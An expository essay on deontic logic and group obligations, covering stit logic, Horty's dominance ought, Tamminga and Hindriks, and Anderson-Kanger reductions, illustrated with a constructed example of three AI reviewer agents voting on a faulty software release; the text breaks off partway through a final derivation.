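# Group obligations in deontic logic and shared responsibility among AI agents

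## Obligations, agents and groups in logic

Deontic logic is the study of what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), though Ernst Mally had begun work on it in 1926. The system that became the field's benchmark has a symbol for "it is obligatory that" but no symbol for the agent who has the obligation. Logicians later added agents, and then groups of agents. Groups matter because some outcomes depend on what several agents do together. AI systems made up of several agents are a recent source of such outcomes, which raises the question of which agents share responsibility when one of these systems produces a bad result.

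In a constructed example, a software company has three AI reviewers, a, b and c. Each votes to approve or block every release without seeing the others' votes, and a release ships if at least two approve. A faulty release ships, and someone asks who is responsible.

Three reviewers with two options each can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Each combination of one action per agent is called an action profile.

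| Profile | a | b | c | Faulty release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approves | approves | approves | ships |
| 2 | approves | approves | blocks | ships |
| 3 | approves | blocks | approves | ships |
| 4 | blocks | approves | approves | ships |
| 5 | approves | blocks | blocks | stays back |
| 6 | blocks | approves | blocks | stays back |
| 7 | blocks | blocks | approves | stays back |
| 8 | blocks | blocks | blocks | stays back |

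### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Logicians usually explain "ought" using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could go, in which every statement is either true or false. Some worlds are ideal by the standard of a given moral code or rulebook. In standard deontic logic, "it ought to be that p" is true exactly when p is true in all the ideal worlds. Something is permitted if it holds in at least one ideal world, and forbidden if it holds in none. The system also requires at least one ideal world to exist. If there were none, every statement would trivially hold in all the ideal worlds, so everything would be obligatory, including both p and not-p.

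Under this definition, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, so a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Alf Ross pointed out this problem in 1941, and it affects other operators that follow the same pattern.

The eight profiles can serve as possible worlds. *The irreducibility of collective obligations* (Tamminga and Hindriks, 2019) bases its logic of group obligation on this substitution. If the ideal profiles are 5 to 8, where the faulty release is held back, then it ought to be that the release does not ship and that at least two reviewers block, since both are true in every ideal profile. But it is false that it ought to be that a blocks, because a approves in profile 5, which is ideal. Profiles 6 and 7 give the same result for b and c.

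This is hard to reconcile with the advice we would give a. If a doesn't know the other votes, its best choice is to block, because blocking stops the release if exactly one of the others approves and never makes the outcome worse. So "a ought to block" looks true, while "it ought to be that a blocks" is false.

Many logicians have nevertheless treated "a ought to block" as just another way of saying "it ought to be that a blocks", a view known as the Meinong-Chisholm reduction. John Horty's well-known argument against one version of the reduction exposes the opposite error. Suppose an agent has $5 and can either keep it or gamble it, which would win another $5 or lose the stake. If worlds with more money are better, the best worlds are those in which the agent wins, and in all of them the agent gambles. It therefore ought to be that the agent gambles. Yet nobody who didn't know the odds would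 say that the agent ought to gamble. *Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) accordingly ranks an agent's own actions by dominance, a comparison borrowed from decision theory, and derives what the agent ought to do from that ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Broersen and van der Torre question whether the argument affects non-standard accounts of "it ought to be", and that Danielsson holds that very similar trouble arises where no agency is involved. If Danielsson is right, the fault may lie in the rule about best worlds rather than in the step from "ought to be" to "ought to do". Combining the standard rule with the reduction still gives the wrong advice, and a theory of who failed in a duty has to start from what agents ought to do.

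### What an agent or a group sees to

Such a theory needs a way to write "a does p". Stit logic, which Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed, uses "a sees to it that p". In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) give the example of someone who decides to go to a concert. That person cannot determine whether any friends come along, but does rule out every future in which he or she stays at home. Acting narrows the possible futures, and a sees to it that p when p is true in all the futures that remain.

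For a group G, the formula [G]p means "G sees to it that p". Write α for a profile and α_G for the actions of G's members in it. Then

[G]p is true at α if and only if p is true at every profile α′ with α′_G = α_G.

In words: hold the members' actions fixed, let everyone else do anything, and check whether p survives.

Let p be "the faulty release ships", and suppose that all three reviewers approved, which is profile 1. To evaluate [a]p, we hold a's approval fixed, which leaves profiles 1, 2, 3 and 5. The release does not ship in profile 5, so [a]p is false, meaning that a did not see to it that the release shipped. To evaluate [a,b]p, we hold both approvals fixed, which leaves only profiles 1 and 2. The release ships in both, so [a,b]p is true. By symmetry, the other two pairs also see to it that the release ships, but no reviewer does so alone.

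The statement "a and b together see to it that p" does not imply that a sees to it and b sees to it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz found this puzzling, since a true conjunction ordinarily has true parts. The calculation removes the puzzle by showing that the comma in [a,b]p joins two agents into one group rather than two statements into a conjunction.

However, the operator includes too many agents if we read it as a finding of responsibility. Tamminga and Hindriks prove that if a group sees to something, so does every larger group that contains it. In profile 2, [a,b,c]p is true even though reviewer c votes to block, because the votes of a and b are enough to ensure p. Belnap and colleagues had distinguished this reading from a stricter one that also requires each member's input to be essential. Under the plain operator, agents also see to things that no one could have changed. The fault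 was in the release before the vote, so "the release is faulty" is true in all eight profiles, and [a] applied to it is true even though a only reviewed the code. Tamminga and Hindriks mention a variant, "deliberately sees to it", which excludes whatever is true in every profile. Under that variant, a no longer sees to the fault, but c is still included in profile 2 because the release ships in only some profiles.

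The same operator expresses ability. A group can see to it that p if there is some profile at which [G]p is true. Reviewer a cannot see to it that the release stays back, because profile 4, in which the release ships, remains possible when a blocks. Any two reviewers can do so by both blocking. This limits who can have which obligation. van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can", and note that traditional deontic stit logic implies the reading about ability: if an agent ought to see to something, at least one of the agent's available choices guarantees it. On that reading, each reviewer can have an obligation to block, but only a group of at least two can have an obligation to see to it that the release stays back. A group here is any set of agents, organised or not.

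All these calculations assume the independence of agents: for every combination of available actions, one per agent, there is a possible world in which the agents all perform those actions. In Lyon and van Berkel's illustration, two cyclists, Jade and Kai, ride towards each other, and each can keep left or right. All four combinations must be possible, including the two that end in a collision. Neither cyclist alone can guarantee that they pass safely, but the pair guarantees it if both keep left, as British traffic law requires of each. Tamminga and Hindriks build independence into their models by counting every combination of individual actions as a profile. For the reviewers, independence means that all eight rows of the table are possible. The verdict that a did not see to it that the release shipped depended on profile 5, in which a approves while b and c block, but three copies of one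 model might never vote that way.

### Kinds of responsibility

Being responsible for the release can mean several things. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) survey the literature and distinguish forward-looking responsibility, an agent's obligation to perform a task, from backward-looking responsibility, the causal link between an agent's behaviour and a failure. Each reviewer had a forward-looking responsibility to check the code before the vote, while the backward-looking question after the vote is whose conduct led to the failure and who deserves blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), some philosophers instead use "forward-looking" for the task of repairing a harm and preventing its return. That task might fall to an engineer who had no part in the vote. Tamminga and Hindriks use the term in the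 first sense, equating forward-looking responsibility with obligation.

Causal responsibility is the weakest backward-looking notion of responsibility. In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, Smiley finds that writings on collective responsibility treat moral responsibility as causal responsibility plus blameworthiness. Most analyses of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): a causal connection between agent and outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act. The profiles in the table give information about control and the options open to each reviewer, but not about what a reviewer knew, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

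Even the causal condition is hard to apply when many parties contribute, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The same entry describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person.

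Legal responsibility serves other purposes, such as assessing liability and compensating people who were harmed. A court may hold a company liable for its reviewers' approval without deciding that any reviewer was at fault. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that proof of negligent policies in operating the agents could shift the balance of blame, and warns that in a system of many AI agents the chain of responsibility may have no unique end. A company can decide beforehand who must answer for the release, though this doesn't determine who caused it to ship. Under a common management scheme that Cranefield and Oren describe, several people may be responsible for doing a piece of work, but exactly one is accountable for it.

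### From a failed obligation to blame

The logic of obligation concerns what agents ought to do, whereas the question about the release concerns what they have already done. Tamminga and Hindriks connect the two with the principle that an agent is blameworthy only if it has failed to fulfil an obligation, but that such a failure is not sufficient for blame, because the agent may have a justification or an excuse. Suppose, in the constructed example, that someone had tampered with the test report b received, so that b could not see the fault. If b had an obligation to block, b failed to fulfil it but has an excuse. Praise works differently, since an agent can earn it by doing more than duty requires.

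Tamminga and Hindriks extend the necessary condition to groups, so a group is collectively blameworthy only if it has failed in a collective obligation. R. S. Downie, however, argued that collectives make no moral choices and so cannot have moral faults, and one could make the same objection to blaming software. The formal theory does not resolve this objection, but it hardly depends on groups having minds. It assumes that a group is just a set of individuals and that the group's action is just a combination of theirs. An agent in these models is anything with a non-empty set of available actions, so the three reviewers count as agents whether or not they are fit to be blamed.

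Under this principle, an agent that had no obligations, or fulfilled all those it had, is not to blame, whatever it caused. Tamminga and Hindriks consider obligations that arise from a single moral code and hold at a single moment, so whether an agent is cleared of blame depends on the code. A reviewer who met every duty under the company's release policy is not to blame under that policy, but may still have failed under a stricter one.

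### What would count as an answer

The answer to the question about the release has to be a set of agents, which may be empty or contain all three reviewers. It must come from a rule that people could have stated before the vote and could apply to the next release. Two simple rules can give different answers. Under the first, a reviewer is responsible if it approved the release. Under the second, a reviewer is responsible if changing its vote alone would have prevented the release. In profile 2, both rules select a and b. In profile 1, the first rule selects all three reviewers and the second selects none, because two approvals would have remained if any one reviewer had changed its vote.

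The rule must also use facts that someone can find out. A log of the votes shows which of the eight profiles occurred, and the company's shipping rule shows what would have happened in the other seven. If the release policy was clear, what it required of the reviewers is on record too. It is harder to establish what input each reviewer had when it voted, and whether it could have blocked on that input. Cranefield and Oren observe that an agent may have to decide, while still working on a task, what information to store in case someone later calls it to account. If the reviewers kept only their votes, the company can apply either of the two simple rules, but it cannot tell whether b had an excuse.

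## What a group ought to do: ranking its joint actions

If an agent or a group can be blamed only for failing an obligation, then blame for the faulty release depends on what the reviewers ought to have done, separately and together. The dominance ranking that determines what a single agent ought to do also works for groups. Horty (2001), in *Group Oughts*, applies it to joint actions and examines how the obligations of groups and subgroups are related.

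In Horty's models, time branches. Many possible histories run through each moment, each history has a numerical value, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has acted. A group's actions are the combinations of its members' actions. Nair (2021) points out in *Deontic Logic and Ethics* that this depends on the independence of agents. Tamminga and Hindriks use action profiles instead of branching histories, so their version applies directly to the reviewers.

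### How the ranking works

A deontic game model, as Tamminga and Hindriks call it, has a finite list of agents and a finite set of actions for each agent. A function d gives each profile the value 1 if it is ideal under a certain moral code and 0 otherwise. The model also specifies which statements are true at each profile. A joint action of a group G consists of one action for each member.

To compare two joint actions x and y of G, we go through everything the non-members might do. Let z be one combination of the non-members' actions, and let d(x, z) be the value of the profile that x and z form together. Then

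x does at least as well as y if d(x, z) ≥ d(y, z) for every z.

If x does at least as well as y, and better for some z, then x dominates y. The set Optimal(G) contains the joint actions of G that no other joint action of G dominates. Writing (G)p for "G ought to see to it that p", we get the truth condition:

(G)p is true if and only if p is true at every profile in which G performs an action in Optimal(G).

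A group fulfils its obligation if and only if it performs one of its optimal actions. A single agent is a group with one member, so the same definitions give the obligations of individuals. If G contains all the agents, there are no non-members to consider, so its optimal actions are the ideal profiles, provided there are any.

A group with finitely many joint actions has at least one optimal action. Otherwise, we could keep moving from each action to one that dominates it until we returned to an earlier action, which would then have to dominate itself, and that is impossible. A group can therefore see to whatever it ought to see to. With infinitely many actions, the chain of improvements might never end. For that case, Tamminga and Hindriks give a more general condition for when a group ought to see to p: for every joint action that does not guarantee p, there must be a better one that does,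 and every action at least as good as that better one must also guarantee p.

### The reviewers' obligations

In the constructed example, let d be 1 if the faulty release does not ship, which makes profiles 5 to 8 ideal. Reviewer a's two options compare as follows.

| Votes of b and c | d if a approves | d if a blocks |
|---|---|---|
| both approve | 0 | 0 |
| b approves, c blocks | 0 | 1 |
| b blocks, c approves | 0 | 1 |
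| both block | 1 | 1 |

For reviewer a, blocking is never worse than approving and is better in two of the four cases, so it dominates approving and is a's only optimal action. Reviewer a therefore ought to block, and by symmetry so ought b and c.

The row-by-row comparison matters because a cruder rule would leave blocking and approving unranked, and a without an obligation. That rule would call blocking better only if its worst result were at least as good as the best result of approving, but blocking can end with d = 0 and approving with d = 1. McNamara, in a review of Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, explains that Horty rejects the cruder rule for this reason. Horty relies instead on "sure-thing" reasoning, by which one action is better than another overall if it is better in every state of affairs that the agent does not control.

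For the pair of a and b, only c's vote can vary. If both a and b block, the release is held back however c votes. If only one of them blocks, it is held back only if c also blocks, and if neither blocks, it ships. The pair's only optimal action is for both to block, and the same holds for the other two pairs.

The trio includes every agent, so its optimal actions are the four ideal profiles, those with at most one approval. Its obligations therefore match what ought to be the case in standard deontic logic. The trio ought to ensure that the release stays back and that at least two reviewers block, but it has no obligation to ensure that a blocks.

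We can now check who fails in which profile. Those left out of the table differ only in which reviewer casts the odd vote.

| Profile | Votes of a, b, c | Reviewers who fail | Pairs that fail | Trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve, approve, approve | a, b, c | all three | fails |
| 2 | approve, approve, block | a, b | all three | fails |
| 5 | approve, block, block | a | a with b, a with c | succeeds |
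| 8 | block, block, block | none | none | succeeds |

In profile 2, reviewer c did what it ought to do, yet both pairs it belongs to and the trio failed. In profile 5, the trio succeeds although reviewer a fails. So a group's failure does not show which members failed, nor does its success show that every member did what it ought to do. Both pairs that include reviewer a also fail in profile 5, even though nothing shipped, because a pair ought to ensure a safe result however the remaining reviewer votes, and neither pair did so once a approved.

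### Groups and their subgroups

Tamminga and Hindriks prove that obligations need not carry over from a group to its subgroups, or from subgroups to the group. One counterexample is enough for each direction, with just two agents who have two actions each. Their stories about a drowning person and two rescuers, Angela and Bob, fit the two tables below, where 1 means the person survives.

Suppose first that either rescuer can save the person alone, Angela by swimming and Bob by using a boat.

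| | Bob uses the boat | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | 1 | 1 |
| Angela does not swim | 1 | 0 |

Angela ought to swim because swimming dominates not swimming. But she and Bob have three optimal joint actions, and in one of them Angela stays on the beach while Bob takes the boat. The pair therefore has no obligation to see to it that Angela swims. The same holds for reviewer a and the trio.

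Now suppose that the rescue works only if both use the same method.

| | Bob swims | Bob takes the dinghy |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | 1 | 0 |
| Angela takes the dinghy | 0 | 1 |

The pair ought to save the person. Neither of Angela's actions dominates the other, so both are optimal for her. Since neither guarantees a rescue, she has no individual obligation to bring one about. If she swims and Bob takes the dinghy, the pair fails to meet its obligation even though neither of them has broken an individual one.

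Angela cannot carry out the rescue alone, but the countermodel that Tamminga and Hindriks use shows that she can lack an obligation the group has even when she could fulfil it alone. Let q be the statement "Angela swims or Bob takes the dinghy", which is true in every cell except the lower left one. The pair ought to see to it that q, since q is true in both successful cells. Angela could guarantee q by swimming, but she has no obligation to guarantee it, because taking the dinghy is just as good an option for her and does not guarantee q.

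Tamminga and Hindriks also use these models to show that one inference about obligations is valid and a similar one is not. The valid inference goes from "i ought to see to it that p and q" to "i ought to see to it that p, and i ought to see to it that q". The invalid one goes from "i and j together ought to see to it that p" to "i ought to see to it that p, and j ought to see to it that p". Holly Lawford-Smith took both to be instances of one principle, and she came to doubt the principle because she rejected the second inference. But rejecting it gives no reason to doubt that an obligation to do two things includes an obligation to do each.

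A group and its subgroup can have different obligations, but never contradictory ones. Suppose that a subgroup F ought to see to it that p and the larger group G ought to see to it that not-p. Take any optimal joint action of G. If F's part in it is not optimal for F, replace that part with an optimal action of F that dominates it. This never makes the result worse, whatever the non-members of G do, so the new joint action is still optimal for G. It guarantees p because F's part is optimal for F, and it guarantees not-p because the whole action is optimal for G. No action can guarantee both, so the two obligations cannot exist together.

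Two groups with no members in common cannot have contradictory obligations either, and the proof is shorter here. If one group ought to see to it that p and the other that not-p, then p is true whenever the first performs an optimal action and false whenever the second does. Since the groups share no members, some profile contains an optimal action of each, and p would have to be both true and false there.

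Both proofs rely on the independence of agents, which lets the actions of different agents be combined freely. If some combinations of votes were impossible, the joint action or profile that each proof uses might not exist.

### Groups that share a member

Two groups that overlap without either containing the other can have contradictory obligations. In Tamminga and Hindriks's example, a person is drowning far off the coast. Angela is an excellent swimmer, Bob is a moderate one, and Charlotte swims badly but is the only one who can operate a motorised dinghy. Angela and Bob can save the person by swimming out together, and Bob and Charlotte can do so by taking the dinghy together. No one can do it alone, and Bob cannot both swim out and take the dinghy.

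| | Bob swims | Bob goes to the dinghy |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims, Charlotte starts the dinghy | 1 | 1 |
| Angela swims, Charlotte does not start it | 1 | 0 |
| Angela stays, Charlotte starts the dinghy | 0 | 1 |
| Angela stays, Charlotte does not start it | 0 | 0 |

Angela and Bob have one optimal joint action, to both swim, because it saves the person whatever Charlotte does. Bob and Charlotte also have just one, to both use the dinghy. So Angela and Bob ought to see to it that Bob swims, while Bob and Charlotte ought to see to it that he does not. Bob on his own has no obligation either way, since neither of his actions dominates the other. The three together have no such obligation either, because Bob swims in two of the four ideal profiles and goes to the dinghy in the other two. In general, if two groups have contradictory obligations about p, no group that contains them both has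 any obligation about p.

Whatever Bob does, at least one pair fails. If he and Angela swim out and save the person, Bob and Charlotte have still failed as a pair, although all three together have done everything they ought to do. If every failed group obligation meant that someone was to blame, someone would be to blame even for this rescue. Tamminga and Hindriks treat failure only as necessary for blame, and this example is a good reason not to treat it as sufficient. The three reviewers never face such a conflict, because every pair's obligation requires its members to block.

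### Act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism and cooperation

Moral philosophers asked a related question before logicians did: if everyone in a group does what is right, does the group do what is best? Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Rule utilitarianism asks agents to follow the rules that it would be best for everyone to follow. According to McNamara, Horty formulates versions of both for individuals and groups, and uses them to test arguments by earlier writers.

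Nair uses a case from Felix Pinkert to show where the theories disagree. Ann and Ben own factories on the same river, and each can pollute or produce cleanly. Each factory employs 100 workers, and 100 people live by fishing downstream. Waste from one factory is enough to kill all the fish, and a clean factory goes out of business if its competitor pollutes. The table gives the number of people who keep their livelihoods.

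| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

Suppose that each owner would pollute whatever the other did. Standard act utilitarianism takes Ben's behaviour as settled, so Ann ought to pollute, because polluting yields 200 and producing cleanly yields 100. The same applies to Ben, yet as a pair they ought to produce cleanly. Horty's dominance theory treats Ben's choice as still open when we evaluate Ann's. Neither of her actions dominates the other, so she may do either, but the pair still ought to produce cleanly. Both theories therefore allow the pair to fail to do what it ought even though neither Ann nor Ben does anything wrong. Derek Parfit, whom Nair quotes, saw nothing incoherent in this. He suggested that acting rightly may be like strength, since people who are each weak may be strong together.

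Horty also defines an "orthodox" ought, which, like standard act utilitarianism, holds fixed what the others actually do. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, illustrate the difference with Horty's example of two drivers who meet on a one-lane road and avoid a collision only if exactly one swerves. After a crash in which neither swerved, a driver may look back and say that, in the orthodox sense, he ought to have swerved. The dominance ought is forward-looking, and since either choice could have led to a collision, it gives no ground for blaming him.

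Applied to the reviewers, the two oughts give different lists of individuals who fail.

| Profile | Votes of a, b, c | Fail under the dominance ought | Fail under the orthodox ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve, approve, approve | a, b, c | none |
| 2 | approve, approve, block | a, b | a, b |
| 5 | approve, block, block | a | none |
| 8 | block, block, block | none | none |

In profile 1, no individual reviewer violates the orthodox ought, because two approvals remain whatever any one reviewer does. All three pairs and the trio still violate it. When the release ships, the reviewers who violate the dominance ought are exactly those who approved, while those who violate the orthodox ought are the ones who could have stopped the release by changing their own vote. The two simple rules for assigning responsibility therefore rest on different accounts of obligation. The dominance ought suits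 a reviewer who has to vote without knowing the other votes. It also seems the fairer basis for blame, because it still holds a careless reviewer responsible when the others are careless too.

The choice between the two oughts also determines whether a group's success implies that each member succeeds. *Agency and Deontic Logic* (Bartha 2002), another review of Horty's book, reports Horty's proof that if a group's choice is right under the orthodox theory, so is each member's. This does not hold under the dominance theory, since in profile 5 the trio succeeds but a does not. McNamara notes that some of Donald Regan's and Frank Jackson's arguments on these matters are also sound under the orthodox theory but not under the dominance theory.

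Bartha reports that Horty's versions of act and rule utilitarianism sometimes disagree about which actions are right, but that Horty can define plausible versions that always share at least one right action, as long as each theory counts some action as right. In the factories example, dominance permits Ann to take either action, and the best rule for everyone is to produce cleanly, so clean production is right under both theories.

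Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, wanted more than compatibility. He found two intuitions behind the dispute: each individual should do the best he or she can in the circumstances, and if everyone does what morality requires, the result should be the best that everyone could achieve together. He called a theory adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, are certain to produce the best consequences they can together, given what everyone else does. Adaptability implies both intuitions and is stronger than the two combined. Act utilitarianism is not adaptable, because Ann and Ben both satisfy it when they both pollute as well as when they both produce cleanly. It therefore allows the best result without ensuring it.

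Regan proved that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells an agent to do the act that meets some condition. His theory, co-operative utilitarianism, prescribes a procedure instead. Each agent identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else behaves. If Ben is willing, he and Ann both produce cleanly. If Ben will pollute regardless, Ann has nobody to cooperate with and should pollute too, which saves 200 livelihoods instead of 100.

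Horty's theory evaluates only actions, so it cannot be adaptable in Regan's sense. Nair informally proves a weaker result, that if several agents can bring about a uniquely best history, they can never rule it out by all doing what they individually ought to do. Ann and Ben can both do as they ought and end up with 100 or 200, but their obligations don't rule out 300. Nair adds that Regan's argument suggests a principled weakness in any approach that ignores the agents' attitudes.

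Horty's dominance theory is also easier than Regan's to use for judging a past vote. Its group ought applies to Ann and Ben as a pair whether or not either would cooperate. Applying Regan's theory requires knowing who was willing to cooperate, and a log of the reviewers' votes does not record this. Regan said his main concern was theory, not practice. However, Horty's theory gives less guidance than Regan's about what agents should do together when they can communicate.

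### Any set counts as a group

Under the definition, three reviewers form seven groups and ten agents form 1,023. Many of these groups seem like poor candidates for responsibility. Suppose the constructed example also includes a scheduling agent that picks the time of the team's weekly report, which has no effect on the release. The group of a, b and the scheduler then ought to see to it that a and b block, and the group fails whenever a or b approves. When that happens, the scheduler belongs to a failed group despite having no part in the vote.

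Tamminga and Hindriks adopt the broad definition because they want one theory to cover both people who harm the ozone layer without any common intention and people who agree to carry a piano upstairs. They acknowledge that dropping the assumption may well change the results, and they later add plans that a group's members adopt together. Virginia Held had argued that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to decide how to act. Her argument supports giving obligations to some unorganised groups, such as bystanders who could stop an assault together, but it does not justify including the scheduler. The definition is harmless as long as we use it only to work out obligations. To decide which members are responsible for a group's failure, we must also test whether each one made a difference.

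### One moral code and one moment

The theorems about contradictory obligations hold within a single ideality function d. Suppose the company also has a delivery contract, under which the ideal profiles are those in which the release ships. Each reviewer then ought to block under the release policy and to approve under the contract. The theorems allow this, because Tamminga and Hindriks see no necessary relations between obligations that arise from different codes. In *Moral conflicts between groups of agents*, Kooi and Tamminga (2008) study when one or two groups can face such a conflict under one or two codes. Their logic can express the conflict between the policy and the contract, but someone still has to decide which code takes priority before assigning blame.

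Bartha objects to a similar restriction in Horty's own theory, which gives each history a single value for all agents. The theory therefore cannot represent Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each agent does better for itself by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. Bartha proposes letting a history's value vary between agents or groups. The restriction matters less when d represents a company's release policy, since what the reviewers ought to do under that policy does not depend on what they would gain from breaking it. It becomes a serious problem when the agents act for different owners with different aims.

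A model of a single moment also leaves out earlier duties. For example, a model of the vote alone cannot show whether a reviewer broke a duty to read the code beforehand. Horty's book extends the theory to strategies, which are series of choices over time. Pigozzi and van der Torre illustrate the extension with Professor Procrastinate, who can accept or decline an invitation to review a book. Accepting and then writing the review has value 10, and accepting without writing it has value 0. Declining has value 5, or 4 if he writes the review anyway. If we rank whole strategies, the best one is to accept and write, so he ought to accept. If we consider only the first choice, accepting may lead to 10 or 0, so it does not dominate declining and he has no obligation to accept. What an agent ought to do now can therefore depend on how many of its later choices we include, and a one-moment model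 includes none.

### Dominance ignores probability

Horty leaves probabilities out because, as McNamara explains, he thinks the probabilities of outcomes are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other agents' choices. McNamara objects that leaving them out yields far too few obligations. Suppose someone has to drive to an appointment. At every junction another driver could run a red light and kill him, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and the theory does not require him to keep the appointment. In ordinary life we ignore such possibilities without calculating their probabilities.

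The reviewers' obligations are just as easily lost. Suppose an operator can switch on a setting that treats a unanimous block as a malfunction and ships the release anyway. If b and c block while the setting is on, the release ships if a blocks but is held back if a approves. Blocking is worse than approving in this case, so it no longer dominates, and a has no obligation to block, no matter how unlikely the operator is to use the setting.

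One reply is to reintroduce probabilities. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021), an agent ought to see to it that p if p follows from every action with the highest expected value, given the probabilities the agent assigns. Suppose a believes that b and c will each approve with probability 1/2, independently of each other, and that the setting is on with probability 1/100. If a approves, the release stays back only if both of the others block, which has probability 0.25. If a blocks, the release stays back if at least one of the others blocks, except when both do and the setting is on. This has probability 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.7475, so a ought to block after all.

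The belief-based ought also changes the verdict on agents with false information. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe an anaesthetist who relies on a mistaken chart and gives a patient a drug that is fatal because the patient has recently eaten. She caused the death, but she justifiably believed the patient's stomach was empty, so she did what she had reason to think she ought to do. Reviewer b, misled by a tampered test report, is in the same position. Under the dominance theory, b fails in its obligation to block and needs an excuse, but it may have had no such obligation under the belief-based theory.

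Ramírez Abarca and Broersen define their ought for single agents only. To extend it to the trio, we would need a single set of probabilities for the whole group, but the reviewers may disagree about how likely the release is to be faulty. We would then have to choose one member's beliefs or combine all the members' beliefs, and different choices could give the group different obligations. The dominance ranking avoids this problem because it doesn't use beliefs. McNamara accepts that Horty may be right about what is reasonable for agents who know only what the dominance models contain. This fairly describes reviewers with no evidence about how the others will vote, but a company with a long record of past votes knows more.

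## Obligation defined by violation, for one agent and for many

One way to determine what agents ought to do is to rank their options by dominance. Another is to define obligation in terms of wrongdoing, so that something is obligatory if its absence always involves breaking a norm. Leibniz expressed a version of this idea in the 17th century, describing the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. Almost 300 years later, Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently built logics based on similar ideas, as Frijters (2023) recounts in *An Andersonian-Kangerian Reduction of Term-Modal Deontic Logics*.

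### One symbol for every violation

Anderson's definition uses two symbols. The first is □, where □p means that p is necessary, or true in every possible world. The second is a violation constant, S, which is true in exactly the worlds where someone has broken a norm. Then

"It is obligatory that p" means □(¬p → S).

In words, every possible world in which p fails contains a violation. Kanger instead used a constant for "what morality prescribes", written M here because G already stands for a group, and defined "it is obligatory that p" as □(M → p), so p is necessary for what morality prescribes. The two definitions agree if M is true exactly where S is false, because "if not p, then a violation" is equivalent to "if no violation, then p".

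In the constructed example, the possible worlds are the eight profiles, and S is true in profiles 1 to 4, where the faulty release ships. Under the definition, as in standard deontic logic, it is obligatory that at least two reviewers block, but it is not obligatory that a blocks.

The translation theorem explains this agreement. Replacing each "it is obligatory that p" in any formula of standard deontic logic with □(M → p) gives a new formula. The original is provable in standard deontic logic exactly when the new one is provable in a basic logic of necessity that also assumes that M is possible.

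One half of the proof shows that the translated axioms hold. For example, under one axiom of standard deontic logic, p and not-p cannot both be obligatory. Its translation holds because M is true in some possible world, and if both were obligatory, p and not-p would both be true there. The other half shows that if a formula fails in some model of standard deontic logic, its translation fails when □ ranges over only the ideal worlds of that model and M is true in all of them.

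The theorem shows that a logic of necessity with one added constant can do everything the obligation operator does. If we strengthen that logic by assuming that whatever is necessary is also true, we can also prove that it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is not a theorem of standard deontic logic.

However, a single S is little help in identifying who was responsible. It is true both in profile 2, where a and b approved, and in profile 4, where b and c approved. It is false in profile 5, although a ought to have blocked and did not.

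### Obligations with named bearers

Frijters replaces the constant with a predicate, Q, that applies to a named agent. Qa can mean that a is a good person, or that a violates no obligation. "a is obliged that p" then becomes □(Qa → p). Here a bears the obligation and is at fault if it is broken. Frijters argues that this is closer to Leibniz than Anderson's and Kanger's versions are, because Leibniz was analysing the obligations of a particular person.

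Suppose Qa is true exactly where a blocks, and likewise for b and c. Then in profile 2, Qa and Qb are false and Qc is true. The logic also has variables, so a company can state one rule for all reviewers: for every x, if x is a reviewer, then □(Qx → x blocks).

A second predicate covers obligations towards someone. Q₂ak means that a has not wronged k, and □(Q₂ak → p) means that a owes it to k that p. If a promised a security check to a customer k, a may wrong k by skipping it without wronging the company. Frijters also considers an optional axiom under which an agent that has broken no obligation has wronged nobody. With that axiom, a also has an undirected obligation to do whatever it owes to k.

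Frijters proves a translation theorem for this richer logic. A single □ now has to serve every agent, but a world in which a has met all its obligations may be one in which b has not. Frijters keeps different agents' obligations from interfering with each other by making several copies of each world, one for each agent and one for each ordered pair of agents. Qa is true only at copies labelled a, and a copy labelled a is accessible only if a has met its obligations there.

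Unlike the language of obligations, the language with Q can also express that p is enough to clear a of any violation, using the formula □(p → Qa). This matters for blame, because □(Qa → p) only gives a condition that a has to meet, and there may be others. In the vote, blocking is both necessary and sufficient for a to avoid a violation. If a also had a duty to read the code, blocking would still be necessary but no longer sufficient.

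### A violation constant for each group

Frijters's names stand for individual agents. We could add a name for the trio, but nothing in the logic would connect the trio's violations with the three votes, whereas the group ought does connect them.

Let Opt_G be true at a profile exactly when group G's part in it is one of G's optimal joint actions, those that no other joint action of G dominates. The truth condition for "G ought to see to it that p" then leads to Anderson's definition in three steps:

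1. (G)p is true if and only if p is true at every profile in which G performs an optimal joint action.
2. Those are the profiles where Opt_G is true, so the condition is that Opt_G → p is true at every profile. Where Opt_G is false, the conditional is true automatically.
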